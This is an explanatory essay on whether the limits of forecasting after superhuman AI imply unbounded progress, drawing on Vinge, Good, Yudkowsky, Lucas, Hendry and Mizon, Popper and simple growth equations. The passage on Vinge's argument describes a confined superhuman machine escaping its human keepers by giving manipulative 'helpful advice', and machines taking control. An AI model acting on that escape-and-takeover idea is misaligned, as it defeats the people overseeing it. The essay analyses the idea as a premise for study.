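# Unpredictable or unbounded: what the limits of forecasting say about progress after transformative technology

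## The difference between unpredictable and unbounded progress

Technological forecasters try to estimate what future machines will be able to do, when they will arrive, and how they will change the economy and society. Most forecasts are extrapolations, made by fitting a model to past data and running it forward. This method assumes that the process behind the data will keep working as before. A powerful enough technology can make that assumption false by changing the system the model describes. Artificial intelligence is the usual candidate, because research depends on intelligence, and machines that could do research would change how quickly better machines appear.

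Some writers conclude that nobody can foresee what happens after a transformative technology arrives. Others conclude that progress will then accelerate, with no limit to how far it goes. People often assert both together, and can easily mistake an argument for one as support for the other. The question is whether the failure of our forecasts gives any reason to expect progress without limit.

### Two definitions

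A quantity is *unpredictable* when our models cannot usefully narrow down its future value. It is *unbounded* when it will eventually exceed any finite level, however high. Unpredictability depends on the forecaster as well as on the thing forecast, so better data or a better model may reduce it, but whether a quantity has a limit does not depend on what anyone knows about it.

A quantity is unbounded if it has no *ceiling* (a level that it cannot pass), however slowly it grows. A heap that gains one grain of sand a century forever is unbounded. A quantity with a ceiling might still rise a trillionfold before reaching it.

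"Unpredictable" and "unbounded" both apply to particular quantities, such as economic output, the speed of computer chips or the number of people alive. The claim that the future is unpredictable is therefore incomplete without a quantity. Tyler points out in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that some phenomena become unpredictable within seconds, while others stay highly predictable over billions of years. Each kind of forecast has its own *prediction horizon*, the point beyond which it is no better than a guess.

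The two properties are logically independent, and an example exists for every combination.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | The lit fraction of the Moon's disc, which always lies between 0 and 1 and which astronomers can compute centuries ahead | The number produced by repeating x → 4x(1−x), which never leaves the range from 0 to 1 |
| **Unbounded** | Money compounding at a known rate | The winnings of a gambler with endless credit who bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin |

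A deposit of $1,000 at a fixed 5 per cent a year passes $1 million after 142 years and $1 billion after 284. As long as the bank survives and the rate holds, the saver can calculate the year in which the balance will pass any given sum. The gambler's winnings will also eventually pass any sum, with probability one, but the gambler cannot predict when, and even the average wait to get one dollar ahead is infinite.

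### A quantity with limits that nobody can forecast

The bounded but unpredictable case is less familiar. One example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, the values are 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321 and so on. They always stay between 0 and 1, because x(1−x) is never negative in that range and is at most a quarter, at x = ½.

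Suppose that someone measures the starting value with an error of one in a million. Each step multiplies a small error by the steepness of the map at the current point, |4 − 8x|, which is 0 in the middle of the range and 4 at either end. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the long-run average of the logarithms of these factors. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves that for this map it equals log 2, except for a set of starting points that a random choice has zero probability of hitting, so the error doubles at each step on average. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so after some 20 steps the error fills the whole range and the forecast is worthless.

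Better measurement extends the forecast surprisingly little. Knill's own example starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁶, which is ten billion times smaller, and the forecast lasts for about 53 steps, only 33 more.

Nor does the trouble come from ignorance of the rule. An exact formula for the value after n steps exists, and Weisstein, in *Logistic Map--r=4*, gives it:

xₙ = ½{1 − cos[2ⁿ cos⁻¹(1 − 2x₀)]}

The factor 2ⁿ in the formula magnifies any error in the starting value x₀, which ruins the forecast. But the cosine keeps x between −1 and 1, however large 2ⁿ becomes.

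Mathematicians also know the map's long-run distribution exactly. For almost every starting point, the density of values near x is 1/(π√(x(1−x))), a curve that is low in the middle and rises steeply toward both ends. About 20 per cent of the values fall below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 13 per cent between 0.4 and 0.6. A forecaster who has no idea what the thousandth value will be can still predict, with some confidence, the proportions over any ten thousand successive values, however far ahead they lie.

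This counterexample shows that a process can be unpredictable and still have a limit. It does not show that technological progress has one. We know that x stays below 1 only because we know the rule, and the rule never changes. If our model of technological progress has failed, we may no longer know whether there is a limit, and then we have no more reason to assert one than to deny one. A single technology could still both make our forecasts fail and remove an old constraint on growth, but showing that would take a separate argument.

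### Three shapes on a graph

Three further terms describe how a forecast goes wrong or how growth speeds up.

A *structural break* is a change in the process that generates the data, after which a model fitted to earlier data is misleading. The new data may rise above the old trend or fall below it, and the old trend can't be used to predict which. For example, world population had been growing at an accelerating pace, but in the 1970s it fell below that trend. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* mentions this case.

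*Super-exponential growth* eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage rate keeps rising. On a graph whose vertical axis gives the same space to each tenfold increase, steady exponential growth, like the bank deposit, is a straight line. Super-exponential growth bends upwards and eventually becomes steeper than any straight line, but it can still be finite at every date.

A *finite-time singularity* is a date at which a model's output goes to infinity and after which the model has no values. For example, if a quantity doubles in ten years, then in five, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Growth equations produce such a date when technology feeds back into its own improvement more than proportionally. Exponential growth never produces one, and Tyler adds that no part of an exponential curve is special,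 since every stretch looks much like every other.

A graph of this last kind could lead someone to merge the two claims, because output grows without bound as the date approaches and the forecast ends at that same date.

### What people have meant by "the singularity"

The mathematical word for such a point, "singularity", became the popular name for the whole subject, with unfortunate results. Even in mathematics and physics, a singularity need not involve an infinity. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside, or a watershed where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys we descend into. As Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts, Maxwell held that prediction becomes impossible at these points. Yet nothing there becomes infinite, and the watershed has only two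 possible outcomes.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of machines smarter than people, used it in a sense closer to Maxwell's, a point where prediction fails, than to growth that becomes infinite. In *Singularity* (1998), he claimed that superhuman intelligence is plausible within a few years of further progress and would make later progress "qualitatively less understandable". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

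Vinge's 1998 statement came out of an organised debate. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, and thirteen sent comments, as Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, records. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, observed that different authors, and sometimes one author on different occasions, had used the word for different things, and separated three of them:

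- *Verticality*: a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great.
- *Superintelligence*: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*: a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics.

Even verticality does not amount to unbounded progress, because an extremely high speed is still finite. The definition of unpredictability above concerns one quantity at a time. Bostrom's is far stronger because it covers everything at once except physics.

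Sandberg, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later collected nine meanings from the literature. The right-hand column below, which is not Sandberg's, sorts them by the two claims.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Which claim it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with matching economic and social change | Unbounded only if the growth never stops |
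| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Neither |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Neither |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence appears | Neither |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Unpredictable |
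| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation, for instance from humanity to artificial successors | Neither; a structural break |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Neither; a structural break |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops accelerating | Bounded |
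| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time | Unbounded |

Sandberg wrote of infinite progress that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The one possible exception he found was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory describes an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Even so, Sandberg notes, some people assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. They too mistake a claim about rapid or unforeseeable change for a claim about infinity.

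Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, examined which of these meanings can be true together. He sorted the arguments into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that we can therefore date future inventions with fair precision. The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because we would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do. The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to the statistician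 I. J. Good in 1965, and Yudkowsky counts himself a member. Its core idea is *recursive self-improvement*, the repeated use of intelligent systems to build more intelligent ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky concludes that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the Event Horizon school by making a prediction at all, and the Intelligence Explosion school by assuming that the old pace will hold. The schools are not divided over limits in the same way, since even the strong version of the intelligence explosion says superintelligence will emerge "before it hits physical limits", which assumes that such limits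 exist. None of the three strong claims describes progress as both unpredictable and unbounded.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes much the same distinction in *The Singularity* (2010). He separates a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts neither, and uses "core sense" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence goes to infinity.

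People still use "singularity" in different senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", three days after Elon Musk had posted the same claim. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observes that industry leaders were using the same words for different positions, and Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objects that none of them, so far as he knew, had defined the term. Two news articles supplied their own definitions, neither of which requires progress to be unbounded. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict how the technology will advance, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described a point at which people can no longer keep up with AI as it improves itself.

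*Takeoff speed*, another separate matter, is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from modest to transformative effects on the world. In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a transition that takes years a soft takeoff and one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours a hard takeoff.

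## The view that forecasting fails once machines surpass human intelligence

### Von Neumann's remark

The use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history goes back at least to Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of the electronic computer. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in the form we know.

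The sentence is weak evidence for what von Neumann believed. Ulam was paraphrasing and did not record which of the two men made the observation. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the article as "written in haste". The sentence follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so it is about how people live and what they care about. It mentions neither machine intelligence nor forecasting, and the end of a way of life can be predictable.

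The adjective "essential" may be a clue, since both men were mathematicians. Near a pole, which is one kind of singularity, a function grows without limit, as 1/z does when z approaches 0. Near an essential singularity, a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and it comes arbitrarily close to every complex number in any neighbourhood of the point, however small. Nobody knows whether the choice of term was deliberate. If it was, it suggests a loss of pattern more than a steady climb to infinity.

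Von Neumann drew on a deep knowledge of history, but his record as a forecaster was mixed. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading up to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war, he thought another calamity was extremely likely and imminent, but it did not come.

### Vinge's argument in four steps

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of minds greater than ours. He expected them within thirty years, from computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology, and would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Extrapolating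 to that date is consistent with his view that extrapolation would fail afterward, because the old models are supposed to hold until then.

The argument runs through the essay without a formal statement. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Our models of the future assume that the agents who shape events have roughly human intelligence.
2. Once superhuman agents exist, they will set the course of events.
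3. A lesser mind cannot simulate a greater one.
4. Therefore we must discard our old models, and we cannot replace them with models of the new agents.

Vinge's evidence that forecasting relies on human-level agents came from his own trade, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. A writer can extrapolate the performance of rockets, but a story also needs characters who make decisions, and a writer cannot easily invent the decisions of a much cleverer character. Economic models also need decision-makers, since they contain households and firms that choose what to buy and make.

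His case that superhuman machines would take control rests on competition and the difficulty of confinement. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He also argued that people could not lock up a superhuman machine and use only its advice. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Anyone who thinks people can keep control of such machines will reject the premise that the machines would take over. If human aims continued to guide events, forecasters would still know something about those aims.

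Vinge's analogies depend on the idea that a lesser mind cannot simulate a greater one, though he never stated it outright. He observed that animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He also distinguished a *weakly* superhuman mind, which would be like ours but faster, from a *strongly* superhuman one, which would also differ in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

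The premise that a lesser mind cannot simulate a greater one is false if taken literally, because a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program one step at a time, without understanding it. But a computer may perform 10¹⁵ operations in a second, and a person who managed one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce that second. The premise becomes plausible if it is amended to say that a lesser mind cannot simulate a greater one fast enough to predict what it will do before it does it.

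Even with this amendment, the conclusion applies only to forecasts that depend on working out what the agents will decide. Calculating the date of the next eclipse does not depend on that, and neither does Vinge's own prediction that a confined superhuman mind would get free, since he made it without claiming to know what helpful advice the mind would give.

### Speed, limits and the event horizon

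Three of the four steps concern knowledge: what our models assume, what we can simulate, and which models we have to give up. The other, that superhuman agents will set the course of events, concerns control. None concerns speed, so the argument would apply equally to superhuman minds that took centuries to make each decision.

Vinge made separate claims about speed. He wrote that progress would be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. He wrote of an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

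These claims matter to forecasting because faster progress shortens the prediction horizon in calendar time. A forecast that is good for twenty steps of a process lasts twenty years if each step takes a year, but only twenty months if each step takes a month, even though the forecaster understands the process equally well in both cases.

But none of the claims implies growth without limit. A million years of progress in a century is a ten-thousand-fold acceleration, which is still finite, and Vinge offered no argument that his exponential runaway would continue forever. He came closest when he suggested that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If each new mind took half as long to build as the one before and added half as much ability, infinitely many would appear within twice the time the first one took, but the total gain would never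 exceed twice the first gain. Limitless growth also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and only the equations for an intelligence explosion include such an assumption.

Vinge's 1993 essay does not use the phrase "event horizon" or mention black holes. Others attached this popular image to his view, including Yudkowsky, who named a school of thought after it. The image also misrepresents the physics. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no signal can reach an outside observer. General relativity still describes what happens to an object as it crosses this boundary, and breaks down only further in, at or near the singularity. An astronomer outside can therefore calculate what happens just inside the horizon but can never observe it, whereas people who live through the arrival of superhuman AI will see what follows but, on Vinge's view, cannot calculate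 it beforehand.

### How forecasting models break

Forecasting models fail in several well-understood ways, and superhuman machines could plausibly cause all of these failures, so the argument that forecasting will fail does not need analogies with animals.

One cause is that the fixed numbers in a model, its parameters, turn out not to be fixed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, observed that practising forecasters already behaved as if they knew this. They rarely used data from before 1947, often refitted their equations, and adjusted the constants whenever their recent forecasts had all erred in the same direction. He compared this to assuming that each parameter θ follows a random walk:

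θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + εₜ₊₁

where each ε is a random shock independent of the others. After n steps the variance of θ, a measure of its likely spread, is n times the variance of one shock. Forecasts for the next few months can therefore be good while the variance of very long forecasts tends to infinity. This infinity describes the forecaster's uncertainty. It gives no reason to expect a boom, because with shocks that average zero the parameter is as likely to drift down as up.

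Lucas explained that many parameters shift because they summarise the decisions of people who look ahead, and those people decide differently when a government changes its policy. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that higher inflation went together with lower unemployment, which seemed to mean that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

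In his account, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what is happening to prices in general. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether customers want more of the product, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. They split the difference, so unexpected inflation raises output:

output = normal output + c × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

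where c is a positive number. As long as people expect 2 per cent, a year of 5 per cent inflation raises output by 3c, and an economist who studies the data will find a dependable trade-off. Suppose that the government now holds inflation at 5 per cent for good. People come to expect 5 per cent, the bracket falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. The fitted relation was accurate for as long as nobody tried to exploit it.

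The resulting errors can be large. Lucas examined a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed firms would treat any credit as permanent, but firms hurry to invest while a credit lasts if they know it is temporary. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and equipment that loses 15 per cent of its value a year, he calculated that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit would have about seven times the estimated effect. A credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. He thought the difference would be somewhat smaller in reality, because firms take longer to adjust than he assumed.

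As with any structural break, the error may go in either direction. Lucas also considered a government that adds a steadily growing supplement to people's income. In the long run, the conventional forecast of the effect on their spending may be too high or too low by a constant ratio, depending on the parameters.

A published forecast can change behaviour in the same way as a policy. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives Marx as an example. Marx predicted that capitalism's internal faults would lead workers to overthrow it, but factory owners could read his books and change their practices to prevent the revolution.

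Lucas's remedy makes Vinge's argument stronger. The economist works out how rational people would respond to the new policy and derives the new relation from that, instead of projecting the old one forward. Lucas wrote that this is possible only when there is some confidence that the people in the model and the observer outside it "share a common view" of the shocks that both must forecast. An economist can usually put herself in the place of a saver or a shopkeeper. If superhuman agents made the decisions and no human observer shared their view of the world, she would know that the old relation had failed but could not derive the new one. She would have to rely on whatever she knew about the agents' aims and constraints.

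Models also fail when a variable that was missing from past data comes to dominate. Suppose that the true relation is y = ax + bw, but w has been zero throughout the historical record. The data then contain no information about b, however precisely they determine a. When w starts to change, the forecast is off by bw, and forecasters can't know the size or even the sign of this error beforehand. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the supply of resources but could not account for later advances in farming and birth control. Superhuman intelligence is a variable of this kind, since its value has been zero throughout history.

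Finally, small errors compound. Someone who expects an economy to grow by 2 per cent a year, when it grows by 3, will underestimate its size by 9 per cent after ten years and by 62 per cent after a hundred. If growth is ten times as fast and the forecast is wrong by the same proportion, 20 per cent instead of 30, the underestimate reaches 55 per cent after ten years.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

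In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, the econometricians Hendry and Mizon sort failures of prediction into three kinds, based on what the forecaster knows about the *distribution*, the list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. They illustrate each kind with dice in an article for the Oxford Martin School.

- *Intrinsic unpredictability*: the forecaster knows the distribution, but no available information improves on it. In symbols, D(εₜ | Iₜ₋₁) = D(εₜ), where Iₜ₋₁ is everything known before the event. Nobody can foretell the next roll of a fair die, but three rolls will all be sixes once in 216 tries on average.
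- *Instance unpredictability*: extreme outcomes have a small but real probability, and nobody can tell when one will occur or how large it will be. Ten sixes in a row come up about once in 60 million tries, so with a billion players they will probably come up every day. The popular name for such an event is a black swan.
- *Extrinsic unpredictability*: the distribution itself shifts at a moment that nobody anticipated, so that Dₜ₊₁ ≠ Dₜ. A cheat has hidden a magnet in the die and switches it on for his own turns. The other players' calculations are correct for a fair die, which is no longer the die on the table.

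A run of surprises helps to distinguish a shift in the distribution from a black swan. If a distribution has finite variance, the probability of an outcome at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100. The probability of two independent outcomes that extreme in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. After a shift in the mean, however, surprising outcomes keep occurring because they are normal for the new distribution. Hendry and Mizon give the example of the average age at death, which has risen from about 40 to about 80 since 1400, so living to 80 is now normal rather than an extreme outcome from the medieval distribution.

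Hendry and Mizon prove that as long as the distribution stays the same, having less information makes forecasts less accurate, but their errors still average out to zero. If the distribution shifts and its mean moves from μₜ to μₜ₊₁, even the best forecast from the old distribution is wrong by μₜ₊₁ − μₜ on average, and more data from before the shift cannot help. On Vinge's account, superhuman agents would bring extrinsic unpredictability because they would change the process that generates the data. They need not change its limits, just as a die with a magnet in it still never shows more than six.

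Forecasters can often recover once a shift has happened. In March 2009 Hendry was teaching a course at the Bank of Japan when news arrived that Japanese exports had fallen 40 per cent in a year, which the bank's forecasts had missed badly. The Oxford Martin School article recounts that his audience asked what his methods would forecast for the next month, and he proposed another 40 per cent fall, which horrified them because they expected a return to normal. Exports went on to fall 70 per cent year on year before recovering.

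His adaptive method took the latest annual change and added nearly all of the most recent month's movement in that figure, so that the forecast started from the level the data had reached after the shift. Hendry and Mizon compared this with a conventional model over the three years from July 2008. The conventional forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they recovered. The adaptive method's typical error was about a fifth smaller, although it overshot at the turning points. Neither method could predict the collapse. Hendry and Mizon hold that predicting some shifts must be logically possible, because something in the world causes them, but that it may be very difficult in practice.

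This recovery requires time between shifts. If the distribution changed unexpectedly at almost every data point, they add, reliable inference would be essentially impossible. A defender of Vinge's view can reply that superhuman progress would bring each shift before anyone had learned from the last. That claim about speed would need its own evidence.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

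The philosopher Karl Popper offered a more sweeping argument, which he thought held for strictly logical reasons. His target was historicism, his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to foretell the stages of history from scientific laws. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the five steps that Popper gave in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. In paraphrase:

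1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history on which to base such predictions.
5. So historicism has set itself an impossible aim, and it collapses.

This view depends on the claim that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge. Popper argued that if we could say today exactly what scientists will find out tomorrow, we would already know it, so it would not be tomorrow's knowledge. Naimisha Forest gives the example that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that his argument was not a proof, but said he had a formal proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor,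 human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

If the formal result is right, it applies to every mind that makes discoveries. Neither a superhuman machine nor the scientists of 1900 could predict their own discoveries. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a new barrier to forecasting when machines surpass us. It also leaves open whether a greater mind could predict what a lesser one will discover.

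Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has made his key premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody can have any of it now. But it does not follow that there will be any, or that people cannot correctly predict what later generations will accept. A professor would make the same mistake by arguing that students will not know some of the answers in an exam because nobody can know the answers they do not know. The objection defeats the claim to have settled the matter by logic, but not the practical point that discoveries are hard to predict. Past discoveries have repeatedly surprised people, and the article considers it likely that future ones will too.

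The practical point applies only to predicting the content of a discovery in full, because a full description would be the discovery. It doesn't rule out predicting that a discovery will come, how often discoveries of some kind will come, or what they will do. Mises Wire notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. A librarian can estimate how many scientific papers will appear next year without knowing their results. A doctor can say, without knowing the formula, that a cure for malaria would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year.

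Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that it permits predictions of what will happen under given conditions. McDonough's example of such a prediction is that particular tax cuts, in an economy whose state we know precisely, will bring growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next twelve months if no catastrophe intervenes.

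The argument is strongest where a single discovery can decide the outcome. Malthus could have predicted the number of agricultural experiments correctly and still been wrong about famine, because the outcome depended on the results of a few of them. Machines that made discoveries faster would make more quantities hard to forecast, and over shorter periods. But Popper's premises do not specify how much remains to be known. European navigators could not say what lay on unmapped coasts, although they knew that the globe was finite and that the map would one day be complete.

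### The weak reading and the strong reading

The claim that forecasting fails once machines surpass human intelligence can be read weakly, to mean that forecasts become much worse, or strongly, to mean that nothing at all can be known about what follows.

Vinge (2005) took the weak reading in a talk, saying that what lies beyond a singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Some phrases in his 1993 essay suggest the strong reading, such as one about throwing away all previous rules. But in the same essay he predicted that progress would speed up, thought the new world would still have uses for machines of merely human ability, and offered the rise of humankind as an analogy. Bostrom and Hanson both objected to the strong reading in the 1998 debate, and Vinge replied.

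*What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026) is a recent example of the strong reading. It is a blog post whose prose, according to a note at the end, was written by an AI from a human's outline. It defines the singularity as the point past which "we can't really predict anything". It argues that only superhuman AI would end prediction, because human-level AI would be like adding a billion professionals, and we already know what professionals do. However, the mechanisms that break economic models do not require superhuman intelligence. A billion extra professionals would be a very large change in a variable that has hardly moved before, and would shift wages, prices and the pace of research beyond the range of existing data.

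The weak reading is an empirical claim, and precedent supports it. Hendry and Mizon find many major shifts in any period longer than about fifty years since 1400, with new technology among the causes. Showing that superhuman machines would make forecasting much worse would require forecasts of named quantities, recorded in advance, along with the outcomes. If the claim is right, errors should grow as machines take over more of the decisions that affect a quantity, and grow less where people still make those decisions. The comparison would also have to account for the pace of change. If errors per year increase only because more happens in a year, forecasters understand the process as well as before. Fields in which machines already outperform people could provide a partial test now.

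The strong reading covers every quantity, so no collection of failed forecasts could establish it. A model's failure to predict wages, for example, may have no bearing on whether we can predict births or the orbit of the Moon. Establishing the strong reading would require a general proof that no method will do better than a guess about anything. Neither Vinge's argument nor Popper's provides one, since we make many forecasts without simulating anyone's decisions or knowing what anyone will discover. One reliable forecast of the world after superhuman AI would refute the strong reading, and anyone who accepts it must also give up the claim that progress will then be limitless.

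## The view that progress could accelerate without limit

People who expect runaway progress usually base their argument on a feedback loop rather than on the failure of forecasts. Research produces better technology, which speeds up research. They can write this loop as an equation and, in some versions, calculate a date on which output becomes infinite. The conclusion that progress has no limit depends on the equation's assumptions.

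### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the original argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He wrote that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

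Good's argument shows that the first such machine could design a better one, but not how much better, and "far behind" does not mean infinitely far behind. If each machine designed a better one, as Good said it could, but each gain were half the previous gain, the total improvement would still be finite.

Chalmers later stated the missing assumption as the proportionality thesis, which holds that, within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about returns on investment: how much an AI gains when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. He compared this return to the multiplication factor of a nuclear chain reaction, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, and set out the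 case for three possible values.

- *Below 1*: improvement fizzles out. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an effort w yields an ability of about log w. Reinvesting the gain then hardly helps. If w is a million, log w is 13.8, and adding 13.8 to the original million raises the result by about one part in a million.
- *Slightly above 1*: growth speeds up gradually. The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades.
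- *Far above 1*: growth explodes. Our ancestors' mental abilities improved substantially without needing exponentially more natural selection for each gain. People then made all their later discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent of both.

All three arguments extrapolate from something other than machines that design machines, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

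### The growth equation

Most recent models express these returns with an exponent. Let A be some measure of technology or of AI ability, and let the speed at which it grows depend on its present level:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k is a positive constant and r is the *growth exponent*. Doubling A makes it grow no faster if r is 0, twice as fast if r is 1, and four times as fast if r is 2.

To solve the equation, put everything that contains A on one side, dA/Aʳ = k dt, and integrate. If A starts at A₀ and r is not 1, the result is

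A(t) = [A₀¹⁻ʳ − (r − 1)kt]^(1/(1−r))

When r is below 1, the bracket rises steadily, A grows like a power of time, and its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. With r = ½, for example, A eventually grows as the square of time. When r is exactly 1, the formula does not apply, and A grows exponentially as A₀eᵏᵗ, at a constant percentage rate.

When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at a definite time. The power outside it is now negative, so A goes to infinity at that moment:

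t* = 1 / [(r − 1)kA₀ʳ⁻¹]

The initial growth rate is kA₀ʳ⁻¹, so the date depends only on that rate and on r. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| Growth exponent r | Level after 9 years | Level after 100 years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 4.6 | Never |
| 0 | 1.9 | 11 | Never |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 36 | Never |
| 1 | 2.5 | 22,026 | Never |
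| 1.1 | 2.6 | – | After 100 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | – | After 20 years |
| 2 | 10 | – | After 10 years |

After nine years, the levels for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by only about 4 per cent, which is too little for rough data to tell them apart. Yet only the process with r = 1.1 ever becomes infinite, and it does so within a century.

For every r in the table, even −1, A eventually passes any level you choose, because kAʳ stays positive however large A becomes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord remarks that diminishing returns alone cannot halt progress in models of this kind, and that this is a by-product of their simple form. Anyone who chooses this equation has therefore already assumed that progress is unbounded, and the exponent determines only how fast A grows.

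In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) shows how such a model produces a date. Only as an illustration, he measured AI by processor performance and assumed that it doubles every 18 months and starts at a hundredth of human ability. Human engineers would need ten years to close the gap. AI would then take over the engineering, r would become 2, and the model would reach infinity a little over two years later. A tenfold error in the starting gap moves the date by only about five years. But the estimates he cites of the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, enough to move the date by 57 years.

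### Solomonoff's machines that speed up their own design

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out one of the earliest models of this kind. In a simplified version that Ord gives, computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

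2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

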